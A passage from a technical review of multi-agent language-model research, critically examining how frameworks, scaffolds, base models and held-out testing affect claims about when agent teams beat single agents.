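### Software frameworks and scaffolds

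Developers usually build agent teams with a framework, a software library that runs the agents, stores their memory and passes information between them. *Understanding Multi-Agent LLM Frameworks* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026) sorts common frameworks into three groups, which differ in the topologies they make easy to build.

In graph-based frameworks such as LangGraph, the developer defines the links between agents, and information moves only along them. Role-based frameworks such as CrewAI and AutoGen derive the links from roles and task assignments, which typically produces a chain or a manager with workers. In simulation frameworks such as Concordia, agents interact only through a shared environment, so the topology is always a star.

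Two chains built in different frameworks may therefore transmit different information, even if diagrams of their links look the same. One may pass a shared record of the work from step to step, while the other passes on only each agent's report.

Orogat and colleagues compared frameworks' design options on the same tasks with the same models. The table gives the best and worst outcomes.

| Measure | Best | Worst |
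|---|---|---|
| Response time, relative to a direct model call | 1.3 times | 117 times |
| Overall memory score | 23.8% | 6.1% |
| Change in planning accuracy | +15% | −30% |
| Success at coordination in large groups | Over 90% | Under 30% |

These ranges are wide enough to obscure most of the topology effects above. But they measure the gap between extremes, and two typical frameworks would differ less. They also don't separate the effect of software from that of topology, because communication structure is one of the design options that Orogat and colleagues compare. The coordination result in particular may be due in large part to how the agents are linked.

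The clearest way to isolate the effect of software is to change only the scaffold, the code around a single model. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, using the four scaffolds that come with tau-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Changing the scaffold moved one model's score by up to 0.267 on a 0-to-1 scale and changed the ranking of models.

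The difference of 0.267 amounts to four tasks, since each combination of model and scaffold had 15. If the outcomes were independent, the standard error of such a difference could be as high as 0.18. The result is still a good reason to control the scaffold, but with so few tasks, and as the largest of several differences, it is a poor estimate of the scaffold's usual effect.

The researchers' own benchmark is a more striking case. An agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service, and the standard scaffold retries failed requests, fetches every page, removes duplicates and submits the result. With this scaffold, Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. When the researchers left these steps to the model and graded the records against the correct ones, eight models scored between 0 and 0.974 out of 1, a spread that neither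 change produced on its own.

The same could happen in a comparison of topologies. If the code for a centralised team retries failed calls or removes duplicate findings, and the code for an independent team does not, the orchestrator will get credit for what that code did.

### What can be credited to the topology

Because the graphs in their search experiment differed only in links, He and colleagues can attribute the difference in payoffs to topology. The effect was small and specific to one task and one model.

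Most results attributed to a topology also reflect other differences between the teams. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the centralised team outperformed the independent team by 9.3 percentage points on average, but it also had a fourth agent, several rounds of work and an orchestrator that compared the findings. One could test whether the communication links matter by keeping the independent team's links and replacing its aggregator with a judge that picks the best answer, as in the ensemble that Tran and Kiela tested. If that closed the gap, the cause would be the independent team's lack of a check on its answers, which a developer could fix without adding communication between workers.

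The losses in converging graphs could be tested in a similar way. Mazumder and colleagues suggest having the merging agent explicitly repeat the constraints it receives. If this instruction prevented most of the losses, the finding that converging graphs lose constraints would be specific to converging graphs with a particular prompt.

Moving a team to another framework also does not isolate the framework's effect if the links between agents change too. When Li and colleagues repeated their SIMAS experiment in AutoGen, the rule for choosing the next speaker changed along with the software.

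## How results change with the base model

On SWE-bench Verified, Kim and colleagues gave every model the same 20 software repairs. GPT-5-nano completed one repair alone and between five and seven in each of the four team designs. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 14 alone and between six and 11 in a team. Testing only GPT-5-nano would have suggested that teams complete at least five times as many repairs as a single agent, and testing only Claude Sonnet 4 would have suggested that they complete fewer. Scores from 20 tasks are imprecise, but for each model, all four team designs changed the score in the same direction. Even if it runs many tasks, a study with one base model has a sample of one for claims about language models in general.

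### Why models respond differently to teamwork

Some models play assigned roles better than others. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate*, tested two older models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Alone, Pixtral Large scored 43.1% and Claude 3.5 scored 44.4%. Each model then played all three parts in a debate where one agent defends an answer, another opposes it and a judge decides. Pixtral scored 44.6% and Claude 54.2%, which widened the gap between them from 1.3 to 9.6 percentage points. On questions about real-world images, the same debate lowered Pixtral's score from 70.3% to 62.2% and left Claude's almost unchanged. In one log, a model asked to draft the opponent's case instead agreed with a wrong answer, which would have left the judge with no disagreement to settle.

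Models also differ in how well they use a long context, and so in how much they lose when another agent shortens it for them. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, express this as a trade-off. If M is everything the first agent has in its context and m is the message it passes on, the gain from sending m instead of M is

G = H(M | m) − βΔ(m)

Here H(M | m) is the amount of context that the message leaves out, Δ(m) is the amount of useful information lost, and β is a weight that rises with the capability of the model reading the message. Suppose a message leaves out 6 units of context and loses 2 units of useful information. The gain is +2 for a weak model with β = 2 and −2 for a strong model with β = 4. The weak model benefits from the shorter context, but the strong model does not because it could have used the omitted information.

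Yu and colleagues made 18 comparisons across five benchmarks and three models, from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3.5-27B. Teams consistently helped when messages kept nearly everything the next agent needed, especially with weaker models. When messages lost needed information, the gains shrank or reversed, especially with stronger models. These results fit the formula, but nobody can determine β for a new model before testing it. The formula also counts everything left out of a message as a benefit, so even an empty message produces a gain if β is small enough. The two taxes that Anchan and Sen propose are easier to test because a developer can measure them for each model.

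Finally, when a stronger model solves more tasks on its own, a team has fewer failures to fix and more successes to turn into failures. An orchestrator that checks its workers' findings faces the same trade-off, but over individual findings rather than whole tasks. If a team fixes failures at the same rate as it spoils successes, it breaks even with a single agent that solves 50% of the tasks. If it fixes failures at three times that rate, it breaks even at 75%. Every team that does some of both therefore has a threshold above which it does worse than the single agent, and that threshold depends on the pipeline and the model.

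### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues put this threshold at about 45%, and call the disappearance of gains above it capability saturation. The number comes from their regression, in which the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P_SA

where P_SA is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect reaches zero at 0.17 standard deviations above the average, which they convert to a score of about 45%.

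The regression supports the threshold only weakly. The first coefficient, the effect of team size, is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The average single-agent score is about 46%, and if the standard deviation is, say, 20 points, the uncertainty in that coefficient alone allows a threshold anywhere from 39% to 59%.

The second coefficient, which represents the decline itself, is not significant once the analysis allows for similarities between results on the same benchmark (p = 0.105). It also narrowly misses significance after a correction for testing 19 coefficients at once (p = 0.084). Kim and colleagues still call saturation their most robust finding, because the coefficient for the single agent's score remains significant in both analyses. But that coefficient only means that all systems tend to do better where a single agent does well, not that the gain from teamwork shrinks.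 In the published abstract, they call the threshold a "practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

#### The 94% match

In a further check on eight models, each run on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the rule gave the right direction in 15 of 16 model-benchmark pairs (94%). The exception was GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, which scored 65% alone and 70% in a decentralised team. The regression behind the threshold included both benchmarks, so the check is not a test on unseen data.

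The check also compares the single agent with the best of four teams. If all five systems were equally good, one of the teams would still come out ahead by chance in up to 80% of cases. Gains below the threshold are therefore weaker evidence than losses above it. Counting each team's result separately makes the comparison easier to interpret.

| Single agent's score | Team higher | Equal | Team lower |
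|---|---|---|---|
| Below 45% (9 pairs, 36 comparisons) | 23 | 6 | 7 |
| 45% or above (7 pairs, 28 comparisons) | 1 | 0 | 27 |

On these benchmarks, a high single-agent score reliably indicated that a team would not help, but a low score was much weaker evidence that one would.

Random error also makes the decline look steeper than it is, as Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, prove. The gain is the team's score minus the single agent's score, so an unlucky single-agent run lowers the baseline and raises the apparent gain. Let b be the true change in the gain per point of baseline, and λ the share of the variation in measured baselines that reflects real differences. The estimated slope then tends towards

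λb − (1 − λ)

Even with no true decline, λ = 0.8 produces a slope of −0.2.

The published scores for the 16 pairs imply a λ of about 0.8, because each score comes from only 20 tasks. The best team's gain falls by 4.7 points for every 10-point rise in the single agent's score, and this artefact could account for up to 2 of those points. The artefact is smaller if the same tasks were hard for the single agent and the teams. Some real decline probably remains, though a gentler one than the scores suggest.

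### The rule in customer service

Yang and Shi tested the threshold on a newer version of tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which a language model plays the customer and the agent has to follow a company's policy. They published their plan before comparing a single agent with a centralised team of an orchestrator, a database agent and a policy adviser. Thirteen pairings of a model and a domain passed their basic technical checks, each with 50 tasks attempted three times.

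The single agent scored clearly above 45% in ten pairings, and the team did worse in all ten, as the rule predicts. The team also did worse in the two pairings where the single agent scored clearly below 45%. Both were on telecom tasks, where Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fell from 34.0% to 12.0% and GPT-5-nano from 32.7% to 19.3%. GPT-5-nano's single-agent score of 42.7% on airline tasks was too close to the threshold to classify, and the team roughly matched it.

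Part of the loss came from a cap on the team's output, set at four times what a fairly long single-agent conversation needed. Without the cap, the Gemini team matched the single agent at 5.5 times its typical token use, but the GPT-5-nano team still scored 10 points lower than the single agent.

The team also had a design flaw, because its orchestrator could not see the definitions of the database tools. Only 25% of the orchestrator's orders to change a record went through exactly as written, against a target of 90%. Yang and Shi found a partial fix but did not repeat the experiment with it. The two losses therefore show that using a team does not guarantee a gain even when the baseline is low, but they are weaker evidence about well-built teams.

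The model playing the customer also affects the results. When Yang and Shi used GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-5.2 as the customer, the single GPT-5-nano agent scored 37.3% on airline tasks and the team gained 10 points, which agrees with the rule. This was the only clear gain in the study.

A model can also score low in one domain and high in others. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 34.0% on telecom but 77% to 79% in the other two domains. A Qwen model small enough to run on a laptop scored 94.7% on telecom, higher than all the commercial models, perhaps because it had seen the benchmark in training. To separate a model's general strength from the difficulty of a domain, Yang and Shi related each gain to the model's scores in the other two domains. The estimated slope was −0.41, with a 95% interval from −1.51 to 0.68, so the data are consistent with gains that fall steeply, stay level or rise as the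 model's scores increase.

### A floor as well as a ceiling

A model can also be too weak to benefit. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Sander, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of three, five and seven agents on Terminal-Bench. GPT-5-mini scored 29.6% alone and 34.1% in a team of three. GPT-5-nano scored 9.7% alone and between 9.0% and 10.5% in teams. The 45% rule predicts a gain for both models. GPT-5-mini's gain is uncertain because it is only slightly larger than its standard error of about four points. The study also reports 71.5% for GPT-5.3-Codex in a five-agent team, but the gain cannot be calculated without a single-agent run.

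Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, 2026) found a similar limit in automatically designed teams. They tested six design methods, including AFlow, with GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compared them with self-consistency over five answers from a single model. The teams did substantially better only on the mathematics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, and only with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a synthetic finance task, a team designed by hand offered a better balance of accuracy and cost than the single model, except with GPT-4o, whose reasoning was too weak for its assigned roles.

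These results suggest that teams help when a task is hard for the model but the model can still do each agent's job. The minimum ability this requires can't be a fixed benchmark score, because GPT-5-nano gained a great deal on SWE-bench from a starting score of 5%, and Yu and colleagues saw the largest gains with weaker models when the messages were good. The minimum probably depends on how demanding the roles are.

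### Three newer models on one benchmark

Kim and colleagues tested their full equation on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, using BrowseComp-Plus. The equation represents a model's capability by its Intelligence Index, which combines scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. The models used to fit the equation scored between 42 and 71 on this index. All three newer models score 75, so the equation gives the same predictions for each.

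| Architecture | Predicted | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.0 Pro | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | **0.560** | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Single agent | 0.521 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Decentralised | 0.496 | **0.48** | **0.50** | 0.40 |
| Centralised | 0.480 | **0.48** | 0.44 | **0.48** |
| Independent | 0.413 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

The equation ranked the hybrid team first each time, but that team always scored between 6 and 9 percentage points below the best architecture. The single agent, which the equation ranked second, came last with both Gemini models.

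Even so, the average error was only 0.077 on a scale from 0 to 1. But choosing an architecture depends on the differences between architectures, and the best and worst were only 0.13 or 0.14 apart for each model. Predicting 0.494, the average of the five predictions, for every architecture would have given the same average error, so the equation's distinctions between architectures did not reduce its average error.

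Models with the same index also differed widely in how much they gained from teamwork. The best team improved on the single agent by 6.7% with GPT-5.2, 38.9% with Gemini 3.0 Pro and 41.2% with Gemini 3.0 Flash. The best teams all scored between 0.48 and 0.50, so almost all of the difference came from how well each model worked alone. In the main experiment, the index correlated at only 0.45 with the models' average single-agent scores across the six benchmarks, so an index built mostly from static tests is a poor substitute for running the single agent on the task.

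The earlier finding that the independent team does worse than the single agent also did not hold across different companies' models. The team did 22% worse with GPT-5.2, as it had on average with the older models, but 11% and 6% better with the two Gemini models. With 100 tasks per score, these gains are within the margin of error.

### Differences between model families

Kim and colleagues report that performance under each architecture scaled in nearly the same way for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, but the reported gains differ much more. On Finance-Agent, the centralised team improved on a single agent by 164% with Google models, 128% with Anthropic models and 70% with OpenAI models. OpenAI's percentage gain is smaller partly because its single agent scored 0.465, against 0.280 for the other two. In percentage points, the gains were 46 for Google, 36 for Anthropic and 33 for OpenAI.

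The family scores are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The three centralised scores (0.740, 0.636 and 0.790) average 0.722, but the reported mean over all nine models is 0.631. With three models per family, the two averages should agree, so at least one family score may come from one selected model instead of all three. The paper also gives OpenAI's single-agent score on this benchmark as 39% elsewhere.

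Model family is also confounded with capability, because the Anthropic models have index values from 42 to 55 and the OpenAI models from 59 to 71. A difference between the two families could therefore be a difference in capability, as measured by the index. Kim and colleagues report the family differences as observations and do not identify a cause. The shared direction of the gains is more dependable than their sizes.

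### Teams that mix models

A team can also use different models for different agents. Kim and colleagues tried 13 such teams on BrowseComp-Plus, most of them combining a strong and a weak model from the same company.

Centralised teams scored higher when the strong model was given to the workers rather than to the orchestrator. With GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano, accuracy was 0.21 with strong workers and 0.19 with a strong orchestrator. The scores were 0.42 and 0.37 for Claude, and 0.23 and 0.18 for Gemini. Each gap is within the margin of error for 100 tasks, but the direction is the same for all three model families. This makes sense on a search task, where the workers find the evidence and the orchestrator can only combine what they report.

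Centralised teams that mixed a stronger and a weaker model scored 12.6 points lower on average than a team made up entirely of the stronger model. Mixed decentralised teams scored 2 points higher, which Kim and colleagues attribute largely to the stronger model in each team.

For Claude, whether the best mixed team beat the all-strong centralised team depends on which baseline score is right. One table implies that the all-strong team scored 0.43, which makes the mixed team slightly worse. A figure in the same paper gives the all-strong score as 0.32, which makes the mixed team 31% better.

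Which model plays which role can matter as much as which models are in the team. In the GPQA debates, Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned Claude, Pixtral and Amazon's Nova Premier to the three roles, and three of these assignments scored 50.7%, 52.2% and 55.6%. Choosing the model for each role separately for every question raised accuracy to 59.2%. Some of that gain may come from extra computation, because this method has every model draft a contribution for every role and then grade all the drafts.

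### Which findings have newer evidence

None of these studies compares a team with a single agent on a model released in the second half of 2026. Anthropic's large coding groups used some more recent models but had no single-agent baseline. The most recent test of the 45% rule, by Yang and Shi in October 2026, uses models from 2025 and early 2026.

| Finding from Kim and colleagues | Evidence on models newer than the originals |
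|---|---|
| Teams rarely help when the single agent is above 45% | Held in all six such pairings with newer models in Yang and Shi's test |
| Teams usually help when it is below 45% | Failed with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, in a flawed team; held for the best team with both Gemini 3.0 models |
| A centralised or decentralised team is best on BrowseComp-Plus | Held with GPT-5.2 and both Gemini 3.0 models |
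| Independent teams do worse than a single agent on BrowseComp-Plus | Held with GPT-5.2 only |
| Families differ in how much they gain | Large differences again, on one benchmark |
| Strong workers matter more than a strong orchestrator | None |

Some of the original results can no longer be repeated exactly. Kim and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the weaker model in all their mixed Claude teams, but Anthropic deprecated it in February 2026, before they had run it on their last two benchmarks. Open models can also become unavailable. Yang and Shi lost access to one build of a Qwen model partway through their study when the library that supplied it replaced the file.

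With newer models, teams will probably still help less as the single agent's score rises, because there are fewer failures left to fix. There is no similar reason to expect the threshold to stay at 45%. That figure would mean that a team turns the single agent's successes into failures at about 1.2 times the rate at which it turns failures into successes, and a new model can change either rate. For example, Anthropic's newer models had fewer conflicts when they edited shared code, which should reduce the number of successes lost and raise the threshold. A threshold measured on 2025 models is therefore a reasonable first guess for a similar team on a similar task, provided the developer measures the single agent's score on that task with the new model.

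## Testing transfer by holding out tasks, domains and configurations

A researcher can estimate how well a finding will carry over to a new setting by treating part of the existing data as that setting. The usual method is cross-validation. The researcher divides the data into parts called folds, fits a prediction rule on all but one, and compares its predictions with the results in the fold left out. The researcher repeats this for each fold, and the average error shows how well the rule predicts results that weren't used to fit it.

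The outcome depends heavily on how runs are assigned to folds. Suppose 20 team designs each attempt 50 tasks. If the researcher assigns the 1,000 runs to folds at random, the rule will already have data on every team and every task it has to predict. To test the rule on tasks it has no data on, the researcher must put all 20 runs of each task in the same fold.

| What stays together in a fold | What the test imitates |
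|---|---|
| Nothing; runs go in at random | Filling gaps in a table of known teams and known tasks |
| All runs of a configuration | A new team on known tasks |
| All runs on a task | Known teams on a new task |
| All runs in a domain | Known teams in a new domain |
| All runs with a base model | Known team designs with a new base model |

### A microscopy benchmark with 53 tests

*Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (Johnson and Abshire, 2026) applied two of these tests to the same data. Johnson and Abshire built agents that operate X-ray microscopes made by Zeiss, their employer. Their 53 benchmark tests range from a single instrument action to long workflows that set up the microscope, take images, analyse them and shut down safely. The 105 configurations differ in the number of agents (one to three), the base model, the randomness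 of the model's output and the documents that agents can look up. They recorded 1,949 runs, whereas running every configuration on every test would have taken at least 5,565.

They then fitted two kinds of rule, a logistic regression and a random forest, to predict whether a run would pass. The logistic regression adds up a weighted contribution from each setting, while the random forest combines many decision trees and can pick up interactions between settings. They scored each rule by its ROC-AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the rule gives a randomly chosen passing run a higher predicted chance of passing than a randomly chosen failing run. The score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting.

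| Held out | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Configurations | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Tests | 0.53 | 0.55 |

When configurations were held out, the rules could use the identity of the test, which was the random forest's strongest predictor. Many simple tests passed under almost every configuration, while long workflows failed under most, so the score of 0.78 came largely from learning which tests are easy. The forest had no such information about new tests, and it did little better than guessing on them.

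A simple formula shows how little an AUC can reveal about the agents. Suppose a rule sorts runs into two groups of equal size, with an average pass rate of p and a difference of d between the groups. Then

AUC = 0.5 + d / (8p(1 − p))

If half the runs are on easy tests with an 80% pass rate and half are on hard tests with a 20% pass rate, a rule that predicts the outcome from the test alone would score 0.80 but be useless for choosing a configuration.

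The same formula makes the low score harder to interpret. Johnson and Abshire conclude that configuration effects were too unstable across tasks to support one overall ranking, but a ranking can transfer perfectly and still produce a low AUC. If half of the configurations passed 55% of their runs on every test and the other half passed 45%, the AUC would be only 0.55, even though a developer would want to know about the difference. A low AUC means that configuration settings do not predict individual runs well. To test whether the ranking transfers, one would compare the configurations' ranking on some tests with their ranking on others.

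The data are poorly suited to that comparison because many configurations were not run on many of the tests, and prompts, software and hardware changed during the study. The logistic regression's score of 0.54 on held-out configurations is also odd, because its inputs included test identity and it should have learned which tests are easy. Test identity may have been encoded in a form that a weighted sum cannot use.

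Two-agent systems more often failed tests by exceeding a limit on time or number of calls, while single agents more often failed by completing a task without calling the exact tool the test expected. Which design scores higher therefore depends partly on how many tests include each kind of check.

Johnson and Abshire suggest giving the prediction rule a description of each task, such as the tools it needs, its expected length and whether it involves images. The rule could then use results from similar tasks. The attention and handoff taxes that Anchan and Sen measured also describe tasks in this way, and have the advantage that a theory links them to the outcome.

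Direct comparison still worked for choosing an agent for known work. Johnson and Abshire used the fitted rules to select candidates, then ran those candidates on the 53 tests and on five new tasks with known answers, such as measuring a printed block and counting its large pores. A single agent with a heavily pruned document collection had the highest overall score. A single agent with no documents did about as well on the 53 tests, which suggests that the elaborate search for settings gained little.

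### What the regression of Kim and colleagues predicts

The regression behind the 45% threshold raises the same question. Kim and colleagues fitted one equation to 260 configurations and measured its accuracy with

R² = 1 − (squared prediction errors) / (squared errors from always guessing the average)

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and an R² of 0 means the equation does no better than predicting the average. R² can be negative on held-out data.

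The cross-validation used five folds, split by configuration. When the equation was used to predict the result for GPT-5 in a hybrid team on PlanCraft, for example, about 36 of the 45 PlanCraft results would have been in the data used to fit it. Even with this overlap, the cross-validated R² was only 0.373. The December 2025 version, with 180 configurations on four benchmarks, reported 0.524.

The fall suggests that the equation fits a wider range of tasks less well, but the two added benchmarks also had only 20 tasks per configuration, so their scores contain more random error, which no equation could predict. The R² in the newer version also varied across folds with a standard deviation of 0.170, slightly more than the fall. At least one finding changed as well. The extra harm from coordination overhead on tasks with many tools was significant with four benchmarks (p < 0.001) but not with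 six (p = 0.211).

Most of the remaining accuracy comes from a few simple inputs.

| Inputs | Parameters | Cross-validated R² | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model capability, tool count, team size | 4 | 0.360 | −238.8 |
| Plus coordination measurements | 10 | 0.363 | −243.2 |
| Plus single-agent score | 11 | 0.358 | −242.0 |
| Plus interactions | 20 | 0.373 | −236.3 |

Adding sixteen parameters raises R² by 0.013. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters, and lower values are better. The full equation's AIC of −236.3 is the worst of the four, although Kim and colleagues write that it is the best.

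The coordination measurements add so little partly because they take one value per architecture. The equation gives the centralised team an overhead of 285% in every domain, so it cannot represent a team that coordinates well in one domain and badly in another. It can distinguish domains only by their tool counts and the single agent's scores. Those scores are almost the same on Finance-Agent, BrowseComp-Plus and Terminal-Bench, which have five, three and two tools respectively. The equation therefore has only the tool counts to account for why the centralised team gained so much on the first, gained almost nothing on the second and lost on the third.

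Measuring coordination separately in each domain would fix this, but a developer would have to run the teams in the new domain to take those measurements, and would then already know which team did best.

#### Why the sample size is six

Kim and colleagues point out that the equation has no parameters specific to a benchmark, and say this enables "prediction on unseen task domains". But each benchmark has a different number of tools, so tool count partly serves as a label for the benchmark, much as test identity did in the microscopy study. All 45 configurations on PlanCraft have four tools and the same tasks, so testing another hundred models there would provide a lot of information about models but none about the effect of tool count. Any claim about how domains differ is based on a sample of six benchmarks.

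One of their robustness checks accounts for this by treating results from the same benchmark as related, which increased standard errors by up to 2.9 times.

| Input | Usual p-value | p-value with six groups |
|---|---|---|
| Tool count | < 0.001 | 0.172 |
| Efficiency × tool count | 0.002 | 0.205 |
| Model capability | 0.008 | 0.059 |
| Single-agent score | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Error amplification × single-agent score | 0.022 | 0.030 |

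The second row is the trade-off between tools and coordination, the first pattern listed in the paper's introduction. It remains statistically significant after a correction for testing many coefficients at once, but not after grouping by benchmark, so Kim and colleagues call it directional. With few groups, this kind of check tends to understate uncertainty, although they describe it as conservative. Even the p-values that remain small therefore deserve some caution.

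#### Leaving out a whole benchmark

The proper test of a claim about new domains is to fit the equation on five benchmarks and predict the sixth. Kim and colleagues did this, but they don't give an R² for the result. They say instead that it highlights the challenge of predicting absolute success rates.

Their published averages are enough for a simplified hold-out test. One can fit a straight line relating the centralised team's gain to the single agent's score on five benchmarks, then use it to predict the gain on the one left out. The figures below are in percentage points.

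| Benchmark left out | Predicted gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | −4.2 | +28.2 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | +11.5 | +0.1 |
| Workbench | −24.7 | −0.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | −7.0 | −1.6 |
| Terminal-Bench | +10.9 | −6.6 |
| PlanCraft | +0.1 | −28.6 |

The predictions are off by 19.9 points on average. Guessing the average gain on the other five benchmarks, without using the single agent's score, is off by 12.9. The full equation has more inputs than this line, but its estimate of how domains differ would come from the same five benchmarks.

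#### The 87% selection figure

Kim and colleagues also report that their framework identifies the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations. They call these "held-out tasks" in their list of contributions, but explain in the section on robustness that the test is within domains. The fitting data included other results from the same benchmarks.

The paper compares the 87% with random choice (20%) and with a rule based only on model capability (54%). A more demanding comparison would be a lookup table that picks, for each benchmark, the architecture that did best with the other models. For example, it would pick the single agent on PlanCraft, where every team design did worse on average. The table might score well on this test without containing any general principle, and it would have no entry for a new domain.

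Their worked examples have the same limitation. They recommend a single agent for planning tasks with four tools and a baseline of 57%, a centralised team for analysis with five tools and 35%, and a decentralised team for work with 16 tools and 63%. These are the tool counts and average scores of PlanCraft, Finance-Agent and Workbench, all in the fitting data. The third recommendation also contradicts the 45% rule. When they used the equation to select an architecture for three newer models, the selection was wrong each time, even on a familiar benchmark.

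### Public and hidden rankings in the AssetOpsBench challenge

Competitions often hold out tasks, with a public score during the contest and a hidden test at the end. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge*, Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) analysed a competition in which agents help maintain industrial equipment such as chillers. Four specialist agents handle sensor data, failure modes, forecasting and work orders. In the planning track, entrants could change how the system plans its work, but not the code that executes the plan. In the execution track, they could change the execution code while the planning stayed fixed. Every entry used the same base model, Llama 3 70B, so the contest compared pipelines.

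Of 149 registered teams, only 11 completed both tracks. The organisers ran each team's best public submission in each track on 11 hidden scenarios. They compared the public and hidden rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed, and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 20 | 13 |
| Distinct public scores | 8 | 5 |
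| Average public score | 54.0% | 54.6% |
| Average hidden score | 42.7% | 53.2% |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.69 | −0.13 |

An appendix gives a lower figure for planning, 0.62 (p = 0.04). That p-value fits a sample of 11, so this figure probably covers only the teams that completed both tracks.

Thirteen entries are too few to support Patel and colleagues' conclusion that public execution scores give no information about hidden performance. A follow-up paper, *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026), puts the 95% interval for the execution correlation at roughly −0.64 to +0.45 and calls the result only suggestive.

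A low correlation would also be unsurprising if the pipelines transferred perfectly. Each score comes from 11 scenarios that an entry either passes or fails, which gives a standard error of about 15 percentage points. If the entries' true success rates had a standard deviation of 10 points, two equally difficult tests of this length would correlate at only about

10² / (10² + 15²) ≈ 0.31

which is well within the interval.

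The hidden tasks were not very new, either. The published lists show that they mostly involve the same machines as the public tasks, although one passage describes them as coming from unseen asset classes. In one public scenario, for example, the pipeline must identify which failure modes of Chiller 6 its supply temperature can reveal. In the hidden counterpart, it must identify which ones temperature sensors and power input sensors can reveal. A large change of domain therefore cannot explain the execution result. Either small changes in wording and detail disrupted the pipelines, or the scores were mostly noise, and 11 scenarios are too few to tell which.

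The 11-point drop in planning is similarly ambiguous. Teams could submit up to 50 times, and selecting each team's best public result favours lucky scores, so some drop was likely even on an equally difficult test.

The public planning scores barely distinguished the entries. A submission equivalent to the unedited starter template reached 72.73%, level with the top teams. On the hidden scenarios, it scored 54.55%, and a rival with a prompt twelve times as long scored 63.64%, a lead of one scenario. The final order also depended on the scoring formula. When Patel and colleagues recalculated the ranking under 80 alternative weightings, the official winner came first in only 44%.

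### Ranking systems by predictive validity

In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel and colleagues propose basing the ranking on transfer. They define predictive validity as the correlation between rankings on a benchmark and rankings outside it, and set out three tests. The mildest holds out random scenarios. A harder one holds out a whole kind of equipment, so that a ranking on chillers has to predict one on hydraulic pumps. The last changes the wording but not the task, for instance by renaming a machine or adding irrelevant details.

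A correlation describes a benchmark, not an individual system, so they also propose a score for each configuration c:

PV(c) = α × mean(c) − β × σ(c) − γ × IQR(c)

The first term is the average score on the benchmark. The second penalises changes in rank across the three tests, where σ is the standard deviation of the rank. IQR is the interquartile range of the scores on individual scenarios, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The weights α, β and γ have not yet been fitted, and Patel and colleagues say they have not tested the proposal.

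The last term would work poorly on pass/fail tasks, where the interquartile range is 1 for a system that passes between 25% and 75% of scenarios and 0 for any other. A system that rose from 74% to 76% would escape the penalty, as would one that failed almost every scenario.

They also list four conditions that would support their case against ordinary leaderboards. This is good practice, but two of the conditions are easy to meet. One is a correlation below 0.85 on at least two of the three tests, which noise alone can produce, as the competition data illustrate. Another is an overlap below 0.85 between the top ten systems in the old and new rankings, measured as the number of systems in both lists divided by the number in either. Replacing a single system is enough to meet this condition, since 9 systems would be in both lists and 11 in either, giving 0.82.

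To distinguish noise in a benchmark's rankings from a failure to transfer, evaluators can measure how well the rankings from two random halves of the benchmark correlate. If that correlation is 0.6, then a correlation of 0.6 with a new domain is not evidence of a failure to transfer.

Some of the cited evidence is about scores instead of rankings. On PHMForge, a benchmark for predicting equipment failures, success fell from 84.1% on bearings to 42.7% on motors, and from 80.6% to 48.6% when questions were phrased loosely, as a machine operator might ask them. These drops are large, but they would not change the ranking if every system's score fell equally.

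### Evidence that rankings outlast scores

Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, studied eight benchmarks and 33 scaffolds and found rankings to be much more robust. The study aims to save money by running only a subset of tasks, which is enough if the subset ranks agents in the same order as the full benchmark.

The proposed subset contains tasks that were solved in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts. A task that everyone passes or everyone fails cannot separate good agents from bad ones. In the standard theory of test design, the information a task provides is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of solving it, so a task is most informative at p = 0.5. The filter removed 44% to 70% of tasks on seven of the eight benchmarks. The eighth, SciCode, had only four tasks in the range.

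Ndzomga compared this filter with other ways of choosing tasks, each time keeping some agents out of the selection. The table gives results for the best method on each benchmark.

| Agents held out | Spearman's correlation with the full ranking | R² for the full score |
|---|---|---|
| One, with others on the same scaffold | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| One, with all others | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| All those on one scaffold | 0.92 | 0.65 |
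| Those submitted later | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| A random fifth | 0.90 | 0.54 |

Averaged over all the methods, the correlations are somewhat lower, between 0.85 and 0.91, but they are still far steadier than R².

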